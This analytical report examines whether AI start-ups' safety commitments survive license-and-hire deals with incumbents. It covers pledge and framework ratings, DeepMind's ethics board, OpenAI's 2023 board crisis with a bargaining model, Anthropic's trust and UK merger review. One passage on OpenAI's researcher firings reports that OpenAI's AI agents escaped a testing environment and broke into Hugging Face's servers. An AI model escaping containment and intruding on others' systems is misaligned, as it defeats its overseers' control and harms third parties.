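Inflection scored higher than Microsoft on only one indicator, which measured whether a company empowers the trust and safety team that deals with misuse of its products. Inflection had written that its team could block malicious users and add safeguards. The researchers found that Microsoft had a council on responsible AI, but they found no evidence that the company had given its trust and safety team similar authority. Google was the only other company of the 16 to earn this point.

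The point Inflection received for its safety team also shows a problem with using the study to judge license-and-hire deals. The researchers based the point on a 2023 document, but the period they were assessing ended nine months after the deal. They had no rule for discounting a description of a team that might no longer exist, and most of their other evidence on Inflection was also from 2023.

The study gives Inflection a single score based on documents from before and after its deal, so it can't compare the two periods. Its evidence on Scale AI ends more than five months before Meta's investment, so that company's score covers only the period before the deal.

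A low score may also reflect a lack of disclosure more than bad practice. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Inflection, Scale AI, Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on protecting model weights. Microsoft met two of the three indicators, and Amazon and Google met one each. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that full openness about security could weaken it. They also question whether this commitment suits companies that mostly don't develop models, which describes Scale AI. Large companies also have an advantage in a study like this because they employ people to write the reports and policies that earn points.

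In 2024, *MIT Technology Review* contacted the seven original signatories for an article on the first anniversary of their pledges. All but Inflection replied. Inflection had by then lost nearly all of the people who might have known the answers.

### The incumbents' safety frameworks

The five incumbents have since published more detailed promises. METR's list *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment.

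Microsoft's framework is typical. It covers three dangers: a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, or carry out complex tasks without supervision. Microsoft first screens a model with standard tests, examines it more closely if it scores well, and then rates the risk from low to critical. A high or critical rating requires safeguards before release, and Microsoft says it will pause development if it can't reduce the risk enough.

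Amazon also sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company must add safeguards. One threshold covers models that could automate AI research. In September 2025, Google DeepMind revised its framework to cover models that could manipulate people on a large scale and to say more about models that might resist human control. Meta's original framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but Meta has since added provisions on losing control of a model.

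Nvidia's framework differs most from the others. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison, finds capability thresholds in the other four but not in Nvidia's, which puts more emphasis on risks in particular fields of use. Nvidia is mainly a chip company, although it also releases AI models. Its deal with Poolside makes this difference more important because Nvidia offered jobs to people who build models.

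#### How strict the frameworks are

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave firm promises more credit than phrases like "may consider".

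No framework scored well, with Anthropic's at 34% and OpenAI's at 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, and Nvidia 16%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 51%, so the low scores don't just reflect an impossible standard.

Apart from Anthropic and OpenAI, which scored highest, independent labs did no better than incumbents. xAI scored 16%, the coding start-up Magic 11%, and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, 8%. With Anthropic and OpenAI included, the independent labs average about 20%, against 19% for the five incumbents. Microsoft's framework is weak, but Inflection, the company it hired from, never published one.

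Google DeepMind scored 11% and Meta 15% on governance, which covers who makes safety decisions and who checks them. These were the lowest scores of the 12 companies. Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft scored between 22% and 24%, and Anthropic scored 49%. Only Anthropic described a position similar to an executive risk officer, and seven companies promised nothing about internal audits. Because of these gaps, safety researchers who join an incumbent through a license-and-hire deal may have no formal way to stop a release.

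Stelling and colleagues scored only whether a framework promised something, not whether the company did it or whether the process was any good. A threshold can earn credit even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model. Anthropic's 34% is also out of date, because it is for a 2025 version of its policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

#### The latest grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives a newer and broader comparison. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and the companies' survey answers up to June 3, 2026. Google DeepMind received a C and Meta a D+. Anthropic received a C+ and OpenAI a C, though OpenAI's underlying score was higher than Google DeepMind's. The institute selects companies mainly because they have the most capable models, and it did not grade Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia.

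The table combines the three ratings. They use different scales and evidence, so they should be compared only down each column.

| Company | White House pledges, to end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incumbents** | | | |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
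| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| **Start-ups in the deals** | | | |
| Inflection | 37% | No framework | Not graded |
| Scale AI | 37% | No framework | Not graded |
| **Other labs** | | | |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F |

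The other six start-ups in the main deals, which had made few public promises, appear in none of these ratings.

The panel found some of the same weaknesses in both incumbents and independent labs. It could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a release without the agreement of senior executives, and it objected that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened commitments, including promises to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

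California and New York hold large companies to stricter rules than most start-ups, since the main duties in both states' laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Audits could provide evidence from inside the companies, which all three ratings lack, but only if outsiders get to see the results.

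### DeepMind and the conditions it negotiated

A start-up's founders can try to protect its safety commitments by making them a condition of the deal. The best-known test is DeepMind, the whole of which Google bought in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders were unusually well placed to ask for conditions because Facebook had also wanted to buy the lab.

Besides the reported ban on military uses, Google agreed to set up an ethics board. In 2019 *The Economist*'s magazine *1843* reported that DeepMind and Google had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the purchase. The agreement would give the board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. No known safety term in a license-and-hire deal is nearly as strong.

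Google never published a list of the board's members or an account of its work. The *New York Times* reported in 2023 that the board met only once, in 2015. The agreement may have remained legally valid, since the event it was written for had not happened, but without meeting, the board couldn't review research that might lead to that event.

DeepMind's founders also spent years negotiating with Google for more legal independence, according to a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* report. They wanted a structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that a single company should not control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks in 2021. By then DeepMind had little leverage, because it relied on Google's money and had lost £477 million in 2019. In April 2023 Google merged it with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind.

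The military condition is harder to track because the contract is private. In 2018 Google made a separate public pledge not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The pledge followed employee protests against the company's work on a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. In 2024 *Time* reported that about 200 Google DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts.

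Google removed the 2018 pledge in February 2025. In a blog post about the change, Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind founder who now runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another Google executive, argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development. Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law. It is not publicly known whether the 2014 condition had already lapsed or still covers some of DeepMind's technology.

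The founders had the most bargaining power before they signed. Afterward they worked for the company whose promises they wanted to enforce, and no outsider was known to have the right to do so for them. Founders who join an incumbent through a license-and-hire deal end up in much the same position.

It is less clear whether DeepMind would have kept its limits on military work if it had stayed independent. Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, which no incumbent had bought, also moved away from bans on such work between 2024 and 2026. Commercial and political pressure probably explains part of Google's change. The ethics board and the failed bid for independence are better evidence of the acquisition's effect, because both depended on Google's consent.

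### Weaknesses of independent labs

Independent labs can break or weaken their commitments without an incumbent's involvement. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. xAI's draft framework had set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks, and xAI left the thresholds out of the final version, which it published a month after releasing the model.

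Google has faced a similar complaint. In March 2025 it released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a model card. Sixty UK parliamentarians later accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied. Outsiders could notice the problem in both cases because the promises were about openness. They would have much more trouble noticing that a company had skipped a test whose results it never promised to publish.

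The dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned the people who deal with outside evaluators. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said it fired them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

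The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had disclosed the incident in July, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

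Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring. The three researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company.

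Outsiders can't determine who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled. The company has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, particularly when an investigation involves a security breach. It had also given METR enough access to produce a detailed public report. But an outside evaluator needs employees to answer its questions frankly. If they don't know which answers could get them fired, they may say less, even if OpenAI had good grounds for these dismissals. The researchers wrote that they feared communications about the firings had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

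Safety researchers who join a large company may not find it easier to speak out. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but found that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticize the company, and by suppressing dissent in other ways.

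## How the threat of a mass move to Microsoft tested OpenAI's charter

A charter can lose much of its force without a license-and-hire deal if the staff have a credible way to leave together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and agreed to take him back four days later. In between, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and the entire staff. Microsoft already had a license to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power, so hiring the staff would have completed the kind of deal it made with Inflection four months later.

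### The board's powers and the charter

OpenAI's board ran a nonprofit that controlled everything else, including the for-profit subsidiaries that raised money and employed the staff. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*'s survey of legal developments, describes how little power this structure gave investors over the directors. A nonprofit has no shareholders to elect or sue its directors. OpenAI's directors owed their duties to the nonprofit's charitable purposes, and normally only a fellow director or the state attorney general could sue them. Investors had accepted a cap on their profits, and OpenAI advised them on its website to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

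In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said its primary duty was to humanity and promised to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. The charter had no enforcement clause. If OpenAI had to keep its promise to stop competing with a safer project, the board had the power to order the staff to stop work and to dismiss a chief executive who refused. The board also decided when OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Microsoft's license did not cover.

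### Four days in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chair of the board, and Brockman resigned the same day.

Investors and senior staff pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. Talks broke down on Sunday, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Just before midnight in California, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft with colleagues to lead a new AI research team. Nadella later testified that Microsoft had finished the legal work for a new subsidiary within 24 hours of Altman's dismissal, The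 American Bazaar reported.

On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter to the board. About 500 signed it at first, and soon more than 700 of the roughly 770 staff had signed. They demanded that the directors resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman. They wrote that they might otherwise move to the new Microsoft subsidiary, where Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, signed too.

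According to the letter, the directors had told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This follows from the charter, because a nonprofit that exists to make AI benefit humanity, and not to preserve itself, could in principle serve its purpose by closing.

Late on Tuesday the board agreed to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. As concessions to the old board, Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back immediately, and Altman accepted an independent review of the events. According to California Insider, Nadella acknowledged at the trial described below that he had vetoed some proposed directors and approved others.

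The review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal, as Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, so staff did not overturn a safety decision. Toner said the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. But the board could not enforce any part of the charter unless it could dismiss the chief executive and have the decision hold.

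### What Microsoft could have done without OpenAI

On the day of the letter, Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher in an interview that Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue the work, even if OpenAI disappeared the next day. "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data," he added. He had reason to sound confident because he was reassuring customers, but Microsoft did not yet have OpenAI's people. His claim about rights was better supported, since Microsoft had held an exclusive license to OpenAI's GPT-3 since 2020 and ran OpenAI's models on its own servers.

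OpenAI had no comparable independence from Microsoft. Altman had told an interviewer earlier in 2023 that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. The nonprofit also had few resources of its own. Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees there before March 2026, GeekWire reported.

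A federal jury in Oakland, California, heard this testimony in the spring of 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Musk, an early funder, accused them of abandoning the nonprofit mission, partly for Microsoft's benefit. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella denied having demanded Altman's reinstatement but acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft. The full amount, divided equally among 770 people, would be about $38 million each.

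Nadella apparently would have preferred not to spend the money. He testified that he feared OpenAI's employees would "leave en masse", which would have been bad for both OpenAI and Microsoft. He also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News. That second motive resembles the one in the talent-hoarding model. But Microsoft's offer could strengthen the employees' threat to leave even if Microsoft hoped nobody would accept it.

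Toner's testimony is the most direct evidence that Microsoft's offer influenced the board. She told the jury that Microsoft's willingness to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. She said it "significantly increased the credibility" of the employees' threats to leave and gave Altman more leverage to demand reinstatement. Toner was on the losing side in 2023 and may prefer an explanation that blames outside pressure, but she was one of the few people who knew what the directors were weighing.

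Microsoft's offer was one of several causes. Sutskever's change of mind left the board with three members who still supported the dismissal, and the board never gave the staff a full explanation. It might have kept more of them if it had shown them clear evidence of a serious safety problem. Most of the staff might have threatened to resign even without Microsoft's offer, since other companies were eager to hire them. Salesforce's chief executive publicly promised to match OpenAI researchers' pay, but Salesforce couldn't offer them OpenAI's models to keep working on, or a place for all 770 employees together.

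### A bargaining example

A license can weaken a board even if the board never approves a deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a lab's board halts work on a profitable model because it considers the safeguards inadequate. The employees' shares are worth 100 in total if the work goes ahead and 40 if the halt stands. An incumbent with plenty of computing power wants to hire all the employees.

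If the incumbent has a license to the lab's technology, the team can resume work within days, and the incumbent can afford to pay it up to 90. Without a license, the team has to start again without using the lab's code and trade secrets, so the incumbent loses a year or more and can afford to pay only 30. For simplicity, employees in this example give up their shares in the lab when they leave.

The board scores each outcome by how well it serves the charter. If the board orders a halt and the staff obey, the outcome scores 10. If the board gives in, the work continues under the lab's charter, with at least some of its safeguards, and the outcome scores 4. If the staff leave and finish the model at the incumbent, the charter no longer covers anyone working on it, and the outcome scores 0.

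| | Incumbent has a license | Incumbent has no license |
|---|---|---|
| Most the incumbent can pay the staff | 90 | 30 |
| Value of the staff's shares if they accept the halt | 40 | 40 |
| What the staff do if the board stands firm | Leave | Stay |
| Board's score for standing firm | 0 | 10 |
| Board's score for giving in | 4 | 4 |
| Board's best choice | Give in | Stand firm |

The board has the same legal power in both columns. With the license in place, however, the board does better by giving in to the staff's threat to leave, so the staff never have to carry it out. Directors who expect this may not order the halt at all.

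A real board can't be sure what the staff will do. Let *p* be the probability that they leave if it stands firm. Standing firm is then the better choice only if

p < (H − G) / (H − D)

where H is the board's score if the staff obey the halt, G is its score for giving in, and D is its score if they depart. With the license, D is 0, so the board should stand firm if the chance of departure is below 60%. Without the license, a departure would at least delay the dangerous model. If that makes D equal to 3, the board can stand firm at any risk up to about 86%.

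The license therefore makes the staff more likely to leave and their departure more damaging to the mission. It also undermines the argument that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. If D is higher than G, the board should stand firm whatever the staff threaten, because it would rather lose the lab than give in. That position makes sense if the team would scatter and the work would slow down, but much less sense if the same people would continue with the same technology at Microsoft, outside the charter.

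The example treats the staff as a single person, but each employee had to guess how many colleagues would leave, since a research team is worth less if only some of its members move. Microsoft's offer to hire everyone, followed by a letter with a growing list of signatures, removed most of that uncertainty.

### The amoral drift argument

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* draws a broader conclusion from the events at OpenAI, starting from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about why publicly traded companies give up social goals. Suppose a bidder offers shareholders a high price for a company that it plans to run in a more profitable but more harmful way. Each shareholder has too few votes to affect the outcome and so feels little responsibility for it. Even shareholders who dislike the plan sell. Directors who want to keep control therefore adopt the harmful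 strategy before a bidder can. Hart and Zingales call this process amoral drift, and their remedies shift power from shareholders to the board or a controlling owner.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people. Both companies limited shareholders' power but gave equity to the employees and technology companies they could not do without, which the chapter calls "superstakeholders". Superstakeholders want profit, as shareholders do, but unlike ordinary investors they can cripple a company by withdrawing their labor or computing power. OpenAI's directors had protection from shareholders, who posed little threat, but not from the staff or Microsoft.

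OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake. Altman's dismissal put a planned sale of their shares to outside investors in doubt, and some investors considered writing their holdings down to zero. The sale went through in February 2024, after Altman's return, at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

The chapter presents its account of the directors' thinking as speculation, and the events fit other explanations. Employees may have trusted Altman, distrusted a board that wouldn't explain itself, or signed because almost everyone around them had. Equity can also discourage employees from leaving. Shares in OpenAI would have been worth little if everyone had left, so employees who cared only about money had good reason to stay unless someone replaced what they would lose. Microsoft's $29 billion, more than a third of OpenAI's valuation three months later, may have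 been meant to replace it. If so, the danger to the charter came from staff equity combined with an incumbent rich enough to replace that equity.

The chapter describes two ways to reduce the pressure. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety goals and fewer if it didn't. But safety is hard to measure, whoever measures it gains power over everyone's pay, and a researcher who receives shares in three years has little reason to worry about a danger decades away. Or a company could borrow money and pay its staff in cash. It could issue bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, or low-interest debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. This requires lenders who will accept a lower return for the sake of the mission, and there are probably too few of them to fund a frontier lab.

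Neither idea deals fully with an outside offer. An incumbent can promise equity to employees who have none, and it can ignore the safety conditions their old employer attached to their pay. Bonuses that employees lose by leaving would make a mass move more expensive, but the incumbent could still pay for it.

### Employees who defend a mission

Employees' power to leave can also protect a charter. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 and started a company that they said would give safety more weight. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned and publicly accused the company of putting products ahead of safety. He soon joined Anthropic. Employees can also put pressure on a company without leaving. Protests by Google employees led to the company's 2018 pledge on weapons.

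The signatories of the 2023 letter said they were defending the mission too, writing that the board had undermined OpenAI's work and lacked the competence to oversee the company. Someone who shares that view could see the reinstatement as a check on four people who answered to almost no one. According to an abstract of their work on LexBlog, the law scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argue that people who appoint themselves guardians of a mission, with power to override investors, can harm both the investors and the mission. They say this happened at Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever used to own.

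But staff who want a lab to slow down are usually in a weaker position than staff who want it to continue. An incumbent will pay for a team that builds valuable models but has much less reason to pay for one that insists on delaying them. Researchers who resign over safety therefore often have to leave alone, find another lab that shares their concerns, or raise money for a new one. OpenAI went on developing models after Leike resigned, but it could hardly have done so if 700 people had left in November 2023. So the threat of a mass departure is more likely to weaken a strict charter than to strengthen a lax one, unless most of the staff put safety ahead of their shares and have somewhere suitable to go.

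### Microsoft's rights after 2025

Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their agreement twice since 2023. In October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, they extended Microsoft's rights to its models and products to 2032. Those rights now include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to last until 2030 or until a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, whichever came first. The companies did not count model weights as research, so this earlier end date did not apply to the weights.

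The board thus lost an important means of keeping AGI from Microsoft. In 2023 it alone could decide that OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's license would not have covered that AGI. Under the 2025 terms, the panel must confirm OpenAI's declaration, and Microsoft's license to models continues even after it does. The license requires safety guardrails, but the companies did not announce what these are or who decides whether they are appropriate.

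A revision to their partnership in April 2026 made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft. OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* says the company may now serve its products to customers through any cloud provider, and that Microsoft's license through 2032 is no longer exclusive. Microsoft kept its 27% stake, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

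If most of OpenAI's staff moved to Microsoft now, they could probably keep working with much of the same technology. OpenAI could use other cloud providers if Microsoft cut off its servers, but it would still have lost the staff. The move would be harder to arrange than in 2023, because OpenAI now employs thousands of people, and replacing their shares would cost far more than $29 billion. Microsoft would also reduce the value of its own 27% stake in OpenAI. Another incumbent could hire the staff, but it would need a license from OpenAI to use the models.

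OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove every director of the business. Under OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can also stop a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, according to Stokel-Walker. These powers would survive a mass departure, but the board also had legal power in 2023. The committee's narrower role may help it in practice, because employees are less likely to revolt over one delayed model than over the loss of a popular chief executive. The published terms do not make clear whether Microsoft could release a model that the committee had held back.

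### Anthropic's trust and founder vote

Anthropic divides control among a trust, its founders and its employees, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before listing its shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors through Class T shares, which carry no right to profits.

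A single Class F share, held by a company the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters, including a check on the trust. If the trust nominates a particular one of its directors, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on a TechCrunch article. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

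The employee vote gives staff a way to object without threatening to leave. They could use it to protect the mission from trustees who neglected it, but since the people who vote the Class E shares often own ordinary shares as well, they could also use it against trustees who put the mission too far ahead of the value of those shares.

If most of Anthropic's employees left for an incumbent but the founders stayed, the trust and the founders would keep their votes, and the company would still have to balance profit against its public benefit. The trustees might hear of a license in advance, because Anthropic's certificate of incorporation entitled them to notice of certain major board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. But notice would not by itself let them block the license, and neither the trust nor the founders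 could make anyone stay.

If the founders left too, and also gave up their places in their holding company, the trust would gain power. The Class F share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, while the trust's share has no expiry date. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that after the Class F share disappears, the board would divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder. The trust's control would therefore be most secure when Anthropic had the fewest people left.

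Anthropic's high valuation offers some practical protection. Each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, and Lichtenberg's figures imply a total of roughly 17 billion. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, the founders' shares together would be worth about $150 billion. The founders could keep those shares after resigning, so an incumbent that hired them would only have to compensate them for any fall in the shares' value, but that fall would be large if the team's departure ruined the company. The same applies to other employees with shares, although a listing also lets them sell some and leave with the money.

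Amazon and Google are both large investors in Anthropic and supply much of its computing power. Lichtenberg notes that their shares carry no votes except where the law requires them, so they can't remove directors. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023 either, but more importantly, it had a license that would have let it continue developing OpenAI's models without OpenAI. Neither Amazon nor Google is known to have such a license for Anthropic's models. If either obtained one, Anthropic's board would be in much the same bargaining position as OpenAI's was in 2023.

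## How UK and EU merger authorities have treated the deals

Authorities in the UK, the EU and Germany concluded that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger, although Microsoft had not bought the company. Only the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had the power to review it. The CMA cleared the deal in September 2024 because it considered Inflection too weak a competitor for its loss to matter. No authority examined what would happen to Inflection's safety promises.

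### What counts as a merger in the UK

Companies generally don't have to report mergers to the CMA, which looks for deals worth examining and can review them after they close. The CMA invited comments on the Inflection deal in April 2024, five weeks after Microsoft's announcement, and opened a formal inquiry in July, according to its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). It normally has four months to act once a deal is public, but it paused that period for nearly five weeks in this case because of failures to comply with its formal demands for information.

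The Enterprise Act 2002 lets the CMA review a deal only if two "enterprises" come under common ownership or control. The act defines an enterprise as "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business", so it need not be a company or other legal entity. Microsoft could therefore have acquired an enterprise by taking over part of Inflection's activities, even though Inflection still existed.

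Acquiring only "bare assets" does not trigger merger review, so companies can grow by buying equipment and hiring people on the open market. The leading case, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2015, concerned SeaFrance, a cross-Channel ferry operator that had gone into liquidation. The group that runs the Channel Tunnel bought three of its ferries, and a cooperative of former SeaFrance employees operated them. SeaFrance had stopped sailing months earlier and its staff had lost their jobs, but the court upheld the finding that the buyers had acquired an enterprise rather than just bare assets.

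Following that case, the CMA asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by acquiring the same things separately on the open market, and whether the extra benefit arose because Inflection had already been using them together. It answered yes to both. Microsoft had gained a team that already had established projects, priorities and ways of working, and that could start on Microsoft's products at once. If Microsoft had recruited equally good engineers one at a time, it would have had to develop these itself.

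The CMA added that the team and its know-how would have been enough even without the license. But in the summary of its decision, it said only that acquiring such a team "may" fall within its powers. If the CMA keeps to the first view, an incumbent can't avoid UK review by hiring a whole team and leaving out the license.

### Microsoft's objections

Microsoft argued that it had hired individuals, each of whom had chosen to resign and accept a separate offer. It contrasted this with the sale of a business, where UK employment law can automatically transfer a whole group's contracts to the buyer. The CMA accepted that the employees had ended their old contracts and signed new ones, but gave more weight to the fact that the core of the team had moved. The moves were also less separate than Microsoft suggested, since its offers depended on Inflection first waiving its right to sue over them,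 and a letter of intent from March 1, 2024 committed both companies to steps for retaining the team. The published decision omits those steps.

Microsoft also pointed out that it had not required a minimum number of people to accept its offers. The CMA replied that companies compete so hard for AI engineers that Microsoft would want some of them even if their colleagues stayed. On that reasoning, the lack of a minimum is only weak evidence that Microsoft wasn't trying to get the whole team.

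The CMA didn't dispute Microsoft's explanation that the non-exclusive license was meant to protect its new employees from lawsuits, but it noted that Microsoft had ended up with almost all of Inflection's staff and know-how, and access to its intellectual property.

Microsoft's best argument was probably that Inflection had kept Pi, its users and its brand, and could license its technology to anyone. When Inflection announced new plans for Pi in August 2024, Microsoft cited them as further evidence that the chatbot's future lay with Inflection. The CMA did not address this argument separately, but the definition of an enterprise covers part of a business's activities, so Microsoft did not need to take over all of Inflection's. The CMA found that Microsoft had acquired Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots, and that the team was continuing at least its work on consumer AI products.

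Microsoft objected that this work could not be separated from Inflection's plans to sell to businesses. Pi was meant to demonstrate technology that business customers would pay for. Microsoft had not continued that business model. The CMA found that the business side had barely started and that most of Inflection's staff had worked on personal AI.

The claim of continuity is the weakest point in the CMA's reasoning, because the team was now improving Copilot, a product Microsoft already had. The CMA relied on internal plans, papers for Microsoft's board and Suleyman's remarks to staff, but it redacted nearly all the relevant passages, so outsiders can't judge how closely the team's work at Microsoft matched its earlier plans.

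The deal also gave Microsoft access to computing clusters. Inflection had worked with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave to build what it called one of the largest clusters in the world, but it is unclear from the published decision whether Microsoft got access to that one. The CMA counted the clusters as part of the deal but said its conclusion did not depend on them.

### Counting ChatGPT as Microsoft's

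A deal must also pass a size test, and in 2024 there were two ways to pass. The first was for the acquired business to have UK turnover above £70 million. Inflection, whose chatbot was free, fell short. The second was the share-of-supply test, which required the two businesses to supply the same kind of product and together account for at least 25% of its UK supply. The deal also had to add to that share. The CMA has wide discretion over how to define the product and measure the share.

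The CMA measured shares by visits from the UK to chatbot websites in February 2024, the last full month before the deal. It used figures for 14 chatbots from the web traffic firm SimilarWeb. Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi each had between 0% and 5% of the visits, so together they had at most 10%. But the CMA also counted ChatGPT, which had between 60% and 70%, because it considered that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since investing in 2019. This brought the combined share to between 60% and 70%.

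Microsoft argued that the engineers it had hired had no share of supply, because they neither owned nor offered a chatbot and the users of Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had stayed with Inflection. The CMA considered that the best measure of the business that had moved was Pi's share just before the deal.

Microsoft also objected that the figures left out some chatbots and all visits through mobile apps. The CMA thought the missing chatbots were unlikely to be popular enough to change the result, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose the 14 chatbots received 100 visits, 60 of them to ChatGPT, Copilot and Pi. Those 60 would be less than 25% of the total only if the missing chatbots received more than 140 visits, well above the 100 for all 14.

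The CMA's power to review the deal depended on Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI. Under the same measure, an incumbent with no link to a popular chatbot could have hired the same team without meeting the test for review.

### Why the CMA cleared the deal

The CMA then considered whether the deal had a realistic prospect of substantially reducing competition in consumer chatbots or the models behind them, using the conditions before the deal as its baseline.

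Pi ranked tenth among the 14 chatbots and was far smaller than the ninth. Its share of visits stayed roughly flat from January to April 2024, while many competitors grew. Pi did about as well as many of them on standard tests of accuracy and general ability. Inflection believed it led in emotional intelligence, but there was no objective way to measure this. Most competitors knew too little about Inflection to comment, though several said other chatbots had similar abilities. The CMA concluded that competitors could easily copy many of Inflection's features if customers came to value them.

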